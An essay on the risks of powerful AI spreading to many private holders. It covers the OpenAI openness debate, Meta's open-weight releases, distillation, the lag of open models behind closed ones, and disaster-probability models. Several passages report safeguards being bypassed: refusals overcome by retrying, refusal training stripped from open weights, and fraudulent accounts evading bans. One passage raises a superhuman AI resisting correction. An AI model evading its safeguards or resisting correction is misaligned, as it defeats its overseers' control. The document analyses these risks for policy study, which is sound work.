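# Powerful AI in many private hands and the risk of an uncontrolled race

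## The choice between one powerful AI and many

A powerful AI system is one that can do a wide range of skilled work at least as well as experts, including work that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. People who expect such systems disagree about who should have them. Some want to limit them to a few careful owners, while others want everyone to have one. Each camp believes, with some reason, that the other's plan could end in disaster.

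A *private actor* is anyone other than a state who holds or builds AI, such as a company, a group or a single person. A *personal AI system* acts for one person or small group, on their instructions. Its user may rent it from a company or run it on hardware at home, and the difference matters a good deal. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability from its first holders to many others. An *AI race* is a competition in which being ahead is so valuable that every side is tempted to take less care in order to move faster.

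In an *arms race*, states build up weapons in response to one another. The cause is often a *security dilemma*, in which one side's steps to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, the neighbours respond in kind, and everybody can end up more exposed although nobody wanted a fight. Commercial races are usually milder. A company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its independence, but it can often buy or imitate what the winner sells, whereas a state that falls behind may lose a war. Companies also have a government above them that can bind all the competitors with one rule, and states have no such authority above them. AI developers are mostly in a commercial race, but it becomes more like an arms race if they come to believe that whoever first builds a strong enough system could overpower everybody else, or if governments start to treat the companies' models as weapons.

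People fear that a single AI, or a single owner of AI, could get so far ahead that no court, rival or electorate could check it. A bad motive or an honest mistake in one place would then affect everyone. They also fear that there could be many AIs that nobody can control, with some holders doing harm on purpose, others doing it by accident, and no single way to shut all the AIs down. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with transformative technologies, discussed both and argued for some compromise, on the ground that complete secrecy and complete openness both look really bad.

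### The dispute of December 2015

The argument took its modern form when OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, gave an interview to the journalist Steven Levy. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted it at length in a reply the same month, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a small number, especially if each could extend an individual human will. Altman wanted AI "freely available to everyone". Levy asked whether that would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said that nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

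The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that fear of a single owner gave OpenAI's founders a reason to enter the race themselves. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he described individual empowerment as the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". By February 2016 Musk was complaining that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that its victory would be really bad news.

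Alexander's reply opens with a parable in which a group of elites in 1920 foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first nation to build it will rule the world. They learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country could control the supply. So they have their physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. But a builder who gets a detail wrong will set it off and destroy the hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household and declares that it has prevented a monopoly. Within a week, both hemispheres are destroyed.

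That story is a problem for Altman's answer because the harm in it doesn't require bad intentions. His answer relies on good people outnumbering bad ones. A good majority can restrain a criminal, but it can do little once a well-meaning person has made the mistake.

The rest of Alexander's post makes the same shift, replacing Dr. Evil with two other developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Alexander thinks Dr. Evil is the wrong villain, since anyone who could control a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds) well enough to use it would already have solved the hardest part of the problem. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to test for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. The hope had always been that the race would be unfair, because the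 smartest researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good.

Publishing the research removes that hope. If Dr. Good's team works out the principles and publishes them but holds off on building, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and builds at once. Alexander therefore concludes that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the speed. If a thousand people have the same design and each would test it for a different length of time before switching it on, the first AI is switched on after the shortest of those tests, and giving the design to more people cannot lengthen that time.

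Alexander acknowledges that all this depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff," in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it too fast for anyone to adjust along the way (within a month, in his illustration). He argues for this mostly by analogy. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, but getting from there to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He suspects that once researchers have a few basic principles, the rest may be a matter of simulating more neurons.

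His other assumption is that powerful AI is hard to control. Programs rarely do what their programmers intended on the first attempt. Even after years of refinement, Google Maps still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google can fix such errors, but a system smarter than its makers might understand that they had intended something else, keep its own aims anyway, and resist correction. The two assumptions reinforce each other, because its makers can learn little from tests on a weak system about a vastly stronger one that arrives a month later.

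Two copies of Alexander's post differ in how sure he sounds. On his blog, Slate Star Codex, he only asks what follows if progress is not slow and control is not easy. In the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he says he thinks both are true.

### What changes if progress is gradual

A good part of Alexander's reply depends on a hard takeoff. He grants that slow progress would probably leave many AIs of roughly equal ability, which people could adjust until they cooperated well. The worry would then be who owns them, and he says OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in that case. His claim that handing out AIs is pointless, because anyone would "have" one so briefly, would no longer hold. Dr. Evil would also be a concern again, because people would be able to use their AIs for their own purposes, good or bad.

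The argument about the careless developer still applies if progress is gradual, but it is weaker. The most careless holder still moves first, but the system that fails is less powerful, other people have time to notice and repair the damage, and the mistake need not be fatal for everyone. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a moderately powerful system can do at once, which Alexander does not examine.

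Alexander's reassurance about monopoly is the least convincing part of the post. He points out that people once feared Microsoft would take over the internet through Windows, but competitors overtook it, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. He argues that an owner of AI could beat the government only by becoming powerful too quickly for it to respond, which would require a fast takeoff, and in that case OpenAI's plan fails anyway. This assumes that the government notices in time, wants to act, and is not itself the owner people fear. A government might never respond to a company that gained its advantage slowly while officials came to depend on its products.

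OpenAI's founders conceded more of the argument in emails than their interviews suggested. A correspondent sent Musk the post on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, agreed that if there were a hard takeoff and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He said it would therefore make sense to become less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it had been built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

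So "AI for everyone" can mean that everyone benefits from what an AI produces, or that everyone has the AI itself. Sharing only the benefits gives Dr. Amoral nothing to build with, but it leaves the owner in control. Handing over the system ends that control, along with any chance of recalling the system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander drew on, also reached a mixed conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). More openness looked mostly beneficial to him in the short term, but complicated after that.

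### Personal superintelligence

The most prominent advocate of wide distribution is now Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. His July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, proposes giving every person a superintelligence that knows their goals and helps achieve them. By contrast, he says, others in the industry would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole. He argues that progress has always come from individuals pursuing their own aspirations. But he adds that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a hint that the company might be scaling back its open releases.

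Zuckerberg gave the safety argument at greater length in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while being wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. Similarly, almost no system would be safe if only one person had superhuman hacking skill, but if everyone had it, defenders would use it to repair everything. He also argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them, however well its makers designed it. Musk and Altman had not made this last point to Levy.

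The lawyer is a good example because courts are designed for evenly matched opponents, with a judge to decide between them. It is less clear that other dangers work like this. Zuckerberg seems to partly agree, since he also wants society to ensure that defenders always have more power and resources, and expects that in some cases they will have more advanced models too. Someone would have to create that imbalance deliberately. The example also assumes that the lawyer obeys the client. Alexander objected in 2015 that talk of who will "use" a superintelligence takes obedience for granted.

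Meta's releases have only partly matched the letter. The company made its name in AI with Llama, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Its Muse Spark model of April 2026 departed from that practice, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). In August, on the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, which ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described as a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer.

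In October Meta released both closed and open-weight models. Its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, came first and stayed closed. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that subscribers would be the first to get Wonder in Meta's personal agent, while Wonder Full went to subscribers of its coding tool. Three days later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model that people could keep. It has 816 billion parameters and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so a determined enthusiast or a small firm could run it, though many people could not. In November Meta also offered Wonder through Google's cloud, again as a managed service, according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to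 Google Cloud*.

People can own a good Meta model and rent the best ones, but renting leaves the provider with a great deal of control. Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), noted that Meta's policies let it train its systems on nearly every interaction a user has with the service, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, with an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. But the trade publication PPC Land observed that he never addresses access that is broad but unequal, which is roughly what Meta's own releases have produced. A free assistant on one side and a frontier model on the other may not amount to a balance of power.

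The evidence from late 2026 on Alexander's assumptions is mixed. In his example of a hard takeoff, an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow on 1 January to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 1 February. In November 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have used its Claude model to help prove the conjecture. If the proof holds, AI took years to reach that point, and several companies progressed at a similar pace. In October, the best models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google scored 58, 56, 53 and 53 on one composite index of ability, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. This looks more like the gradual scenario, in which ownership is the main question.

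Yet Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, responded to the Riemann claim by predicting that AI would soon be "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nobody constrained it, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). His social media post is a forecast and proves little, but it comes close to both of Alexander's assumptions, and he works for the company that argues hardest for personal superintelligence.

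The case against leaving powerful AI in many private hands is a chain of claims:

1. **Spread:** the capability passes from a few developers to a great many holders.
2. **Misuse:** some of those holders do harm, on purpose or through carelessness, that the rest can neither prevent nor repair.
3. **Racing:** developers and users who fear falling behind take less care than they would like to take.
4. **Concentration:** being ahead pays so well that power ends up with a few after all.
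5. **State reaction:** governments that see private companies gathering such power take control of it, or begin to race one another.

The chain begins with what Alexander fears and ends with what Altman fears, so the two may be stages of one process. It can also break at several points. Expensive hardware might keep the strongest systems scarce, defenders might gain more from a given model than attackers do, rivals might agree on a pace, or a government might regulate the companies without joining the race.

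## How powerful AI spreads from a few developers to many holders

A company that trains an AI model ends up with a file of *parameters*, or *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. The company can keep the file private and sell access to the model's answers, or it can publish the file. Outsiders can also get the ability without permission by training their own model on those answers, stealing the file, or repeating the work to build an equivalent. These routes differ in price, and even more in whether the developer can take the ability back afterwards.

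### Renting and downloading

Someone who rents a model sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back through an app or an *API*, an interface for other programs. Starting costs almost nothing, because API customers pay by the *token*, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Some developers also let customers partly retrain a private version. But the customer never holds the weights, so the developer can keep charging for use and adding safeguards, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

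The developer can also cut a customer off, but the customer may still get access through a reseller. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who got around the ban with networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

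Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the whole model and pays only for computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several benefits. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Users' full control of the model also creates the risk, because once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban anyone or fix a weak safeguard, and deleting its own copy does not remove the others.

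Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this is one safeguard that remains when others obtain the weights, but those people can often reverse the training easily. They may not need to. When AISI gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

The supply of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026. Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show new releases in April alone from Google DeepMind and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Z.ai, another Chinese company, followed with GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and promised the weights before the end of that month. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open followed. Some of these releases carry licences that restrict use, but a licence does not stop people who are willing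 to break it.

### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending a rented model many questions and training on the replies. The result is a partial copy, strongest in whatever the copier asked about. The copier pays for the questions and a training run, which Anthropic says is a fraction of what independent development would cost. The original model's owner can close the copier's accounts but cannot retrieve the answers already collected.

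In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three targeted Claude's distinctive abilities, such as coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training material. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could be used to train another model.

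Anthropic gives some specific evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers. It says that technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic offers much less evidence for its larger claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It doesn't estimate how much any rival model improved, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, made under 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so an independent check would be useful.

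It is also unclear what rule the companies broke. Fortune (2026) described the allegation as a violation of corporate law and asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself makes the narrower complaint that the companies violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

If Anthropic is right, a developer cannot stop an ability from spreading just by keeping the model's weights private. A customer can rent the model, distil part of it and publish the copy. Anthropic thinks such a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

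### Stealing the weights

Theft gives the new holder the complete model, possibly one the developer has never released. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves, because breaking into a well-defended company takes skill and money. The thief also needs the hardware to run the model. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy and might not know that one exists. But a thief has good reason not to share the model, so a theft may add only one dangerous holder, while a public release adds thousands of mostly harmless ones.

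### Building an equivalent as costs fall

Even if nobody leaks, copies or steals anything, other developers eventually catch up, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The original developer can only slow its rivals down by keeping its methods secret, since it can't withdraw models they trained themselves.

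Pilz and colleagues describe the process with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *H*(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Over time, chips give more operations per dollar, and algorithms give more performance per operation. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper each year, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, and this *performance effect* helps every developer, including the one already ahead.

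An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose a model's score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its *effective* spending, which is dollars spent multiplied by an efficiency factor. The factor starts at 1 and grows tenfold every two years. A dangerous ability, X, appears at a score of 100.

| Year | Cost of reaching X | Company spending $1 billion | Firm spending $10 million | Enthusiast spending $10,000 |
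|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | $10 million | 120 | 100 | 70 |
| 12 | $10,000 | 150 | 130 | 100 |

The company gets X in year 2, the firm in year 6 and the enthusiast in year 12. By then the company is at 150, so its lead is as large as ever, but it has not kept X from the others. Both sides in the dispute over who should have AI can point to this table as grounds for their fears, since everybody ends up with X and one company keeps the best system.

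If the company spends $10 billion from the start, it has X in year 0, but the firm still gets it in year 6. Spending more early on lengthens the period when only the company has X, which is also the time society has to prepare. If scores above 110 were no more useful than 110, the company would stop gaining in year 4, and even the enthusiast would catch up by year 14.

The steady 20-point gap between the company and the firm comes from the logarithm, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the true shape of the curve. They also relax several of their own assumptions. Leading developers widen the gap by raising their spending much faster than others and by sharing less than they used to. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. It described the design of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but said almost nothing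 about GPT-4's, so new methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing power per dollar roughly every two years. If both rates held, matching a model that took $100 million of computing to train would cost around $160,000 in computing three years later. This projection leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts, which a newcomer would also have to pay for.

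OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of ability. It took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148, with about one eleventh as much training computation. But Anthropic accuses Moonshot, among other companies, of distillation, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the reduction came from better methods and how much from training on Claude's answers.

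### How far behind the open models are

If a newly published model is only a few months behind the best private one, controlling the private one delays others' access to similar capabilities by only a few months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, into a single score.

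From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model available was on average four months behind the world's best model. The lag for each day was measured by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index, each using a random resample of the test results.

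That test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter result.

The true gap may well be larger, so four months looks more like a minimum than a best guess. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, and the measured frontier includes only models that outsiders can test.

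AISI looked only at hacking and found a similar lag. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where a system must plan and carry out a whole attack alone. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks,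 and the networks had no active defenders.

Combining the two kinds of test, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general measure rose slightly, from 3 months in its October 2025 analysis to 4. The two findings can both be right, because AISI's estimate covers only hacking and the methods differ. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results.

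AISI also gives a warning that matters more for forecasting, which is that this kind of lag shows how old the matched model is, but not how long today's best model will stay unmatched. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and the models that GLM-5.2 caught up with all came before those jumps.

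CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI in July and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, and that its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work. It also suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed the frontier models. That would make sense if closed developers block most questions about exploits, because anyone distilling their models would then get few answers about exploits to train on.

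How much a lag of a few months matters depends on what the holder wants to do. Someone who needs a fixed ability, such as breaking into a hospital's old computers, can wait for it. In a contest, a small lead may be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's picture of a superintelligent lawyer for everyone, because the case is still uneven if one side's lawyer is half a year newer than the other's.

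### What it costs to run a model

Having the weights is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to put models through three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the cheapest listed price, and then fitted

log(price) = *a* + *b* · logit(score) + *c* · *t* + error,

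where *t* is time and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where further gains are hard to see. The coefficient *c* gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score.

The price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the fall was nearly half as large. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, provides the most data, with 138 prices from 93 models, while the programming benchmark has only 21 prices from 19 models. Prices fell much faster for good models than for poor ones, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7 in the lowest. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

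Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers made them bigger and let them reason longer before answering. On GPQA, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. So a person with a fixed budget gets better AI as last year's best performance becomes cheaper, but the best current models move further beyond that budget.

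Many of the cheaper models are open-weight. A hacking exercise that used 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ, but prices this low would hardly deter an attacker.

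Running a model at home also removes the hosting company, which might have noticed what the user was doing. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

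That finding is more than a year old, and the strongest open models no longer fit on such cards. The largest card has 32 gigabytes of memory, a small fraction of what Muse Spark Open needs. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who builds local AI systems for a living, forecasts that a single gaming card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Even if he is right, frontier capabilities would take closer to two years than one to reach home computers, because GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the frontier when it came out.

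### Who can train, alter or use a powerful model

Discussions of "widespread AI" often run together three abilities that very different numbers of people have.

Perhaps ten companies can train a model close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's data for the first five months of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had new models at about GPT-5's level or above. Falling costs will let more companies reach that level, but by then the frontier will have advanced. Many more groups can train a weak model from scratch, but for most purposes they would do better to download a stronger one.

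Altering a model means changing its weights, for instance by extra training that removes its refusals. Anyone can legally and technically try this with many open models. A gaming graphics card and some programming skill may be enough to alter a small model, so hundreds of thousands of people could plausibly do it. Retraining a model as large as Muse Spark Open takes far more memory than running it, so probably only some thousands of companies, universities and government bodies can do it. These numbers are guesses based on the skill and hardware required, because this work leaves no public record. A customer who retrains a rented model through an API has less control, because the provider can monitor the retraining and stop it.

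Hundreds of millions of people can use a capable model, if free chatbots count. Far fewer pay for the strongest ones, and nearly all of them depend on a provider that can refuse a request or close an account. Relatively few people can remove the safeguards from an open model, but any one of them can publish the altered copy for everyone else to download.

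## Why many holders may be more dangerous than a few

Even very careful people will cause a disaster sooner or later if there are enough of them. Suppose that each of *n* holders of a powerful AI system has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and that no holder's behaviour affects another's. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

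1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in 100,000, a single holder would cause a disaster about once in 100,000 years. With many holders, the risk would be much higher.

| Holders | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While the risk is small, it is close to *n* times *p*, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles it. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and the risk depends heavily on it. If *p* were one in a billion, a million holders would create a risk of only 0.1% a year. The formula isn't enough to determine whether wide access is too dangerous, but it implies that "almost everyone is trustworthy" is weak reassurance when a million people have the system.

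### Where the calculation is too simple

Some holders are more likely than others to cause a disaster. The total risk depends roughly on the sum of their probabilities, so a million people who would never misuse a system add almost nothing. An average probability of one in 100,000 among a million holders could mean that ten of them are certain to cause a disaster and the rest never will. If anyone could identify those ten, keeping the system from them would remove the whole risk.

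Unequal risk also weakens the case for having only a few holders. A frontier developer works with stronger and less tested systems than its customers do, so its *p* may be far higher than theirs. Ten developers with a 1% annual risk each would produce a disaster in about 9.6% of years, roughly the same rate as 10,000 customers with a risk of one in 100,000 each.

Holders are also not independent of one another. Thousands of them may run copies of one model with the same hidden defect, so that they all fail together or not at all. For a given chance of failure per holder, this makes a disaster in any one year less likely, but much worse if it happens. One successful attack also gives other people the idea.

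The formula also leaves out defence. If defenders stop a share *s* of all attempts, each holder's risk falls to *p*(1 − *s*). If a million holders each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year without defence, stopping 90% of attempts still leaves a 63% chance of a disaster each year, and stopping 99% leaves a 9.5% chance.

Deterrence lowers *p* for people who expect to be caught and would mind. It works better on someone who rents a model through an account than on someone who runs one at home. It does little to prevent accidents or stop an attacker who is willing to die.

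### Harm from well-meaning holders

In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, where he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Such steps therefore happen too often, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good and no one is biased.

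In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. Anyone whose estimate comes out above zero goes ahead. If *V* is negative, the chance that a given person goes ahead by mistake is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as before. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. One person alone then makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four people the chance is about 50%, with ten it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

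Because *p* is much higher here, even a few holders are dangerous. If ten developers each had to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that was too dangerous to release, one of them would probably get it wrong, and nobody could undo the release. Restricting AI to "a few responsible companies" therefore helps less with this kind of decision than with terrorism.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the effect. They can pool their information, vote, defer to an institution, or demand a better case before acting. In one version of the model, each person should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

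Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice against acting alone when most peers would object. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this admission to argue against the advice. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that some extra recklessness did good. For the most dangerous uses of AI, the historical record is poor evidence anyway, because few of those mavericks could have killed millions of people by being wrong.

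### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The danger from many holders also depends on how much harm a single one can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it.

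Nuclear weapons are dangerous but have not destroyed civilization, largely because the material for them is so hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to ban physics or glass, but the secret would get out and old window panes would still be everywhere. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. Alexander's parable of the Model T bomb is similar, except that the people who build the bomb blow up the hemisphere by mistake.

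Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, and the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need every state's cooperation. People's motives also vary widely. Most pursue their own interests, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

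He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear weapons made from glass and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
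| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated inventors miss | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Wide access to AI is mainly a Type 1 concern, while competition between developers is closer to Type 2a. Type 1 risk depends on both how easy an attack is and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a disease that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. A personal AI system that helps people rob banks could be extremely common without making the world vulnerable in his sense.

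Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving towards easy destruction and warned against relying too much on governance. The warning matters because Bostrom's general protection would require far more preventive policing and global government. If there is no black ball, people would have accepted those powers, and the risk of their abuse, for nothing.

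### Ability without discipline

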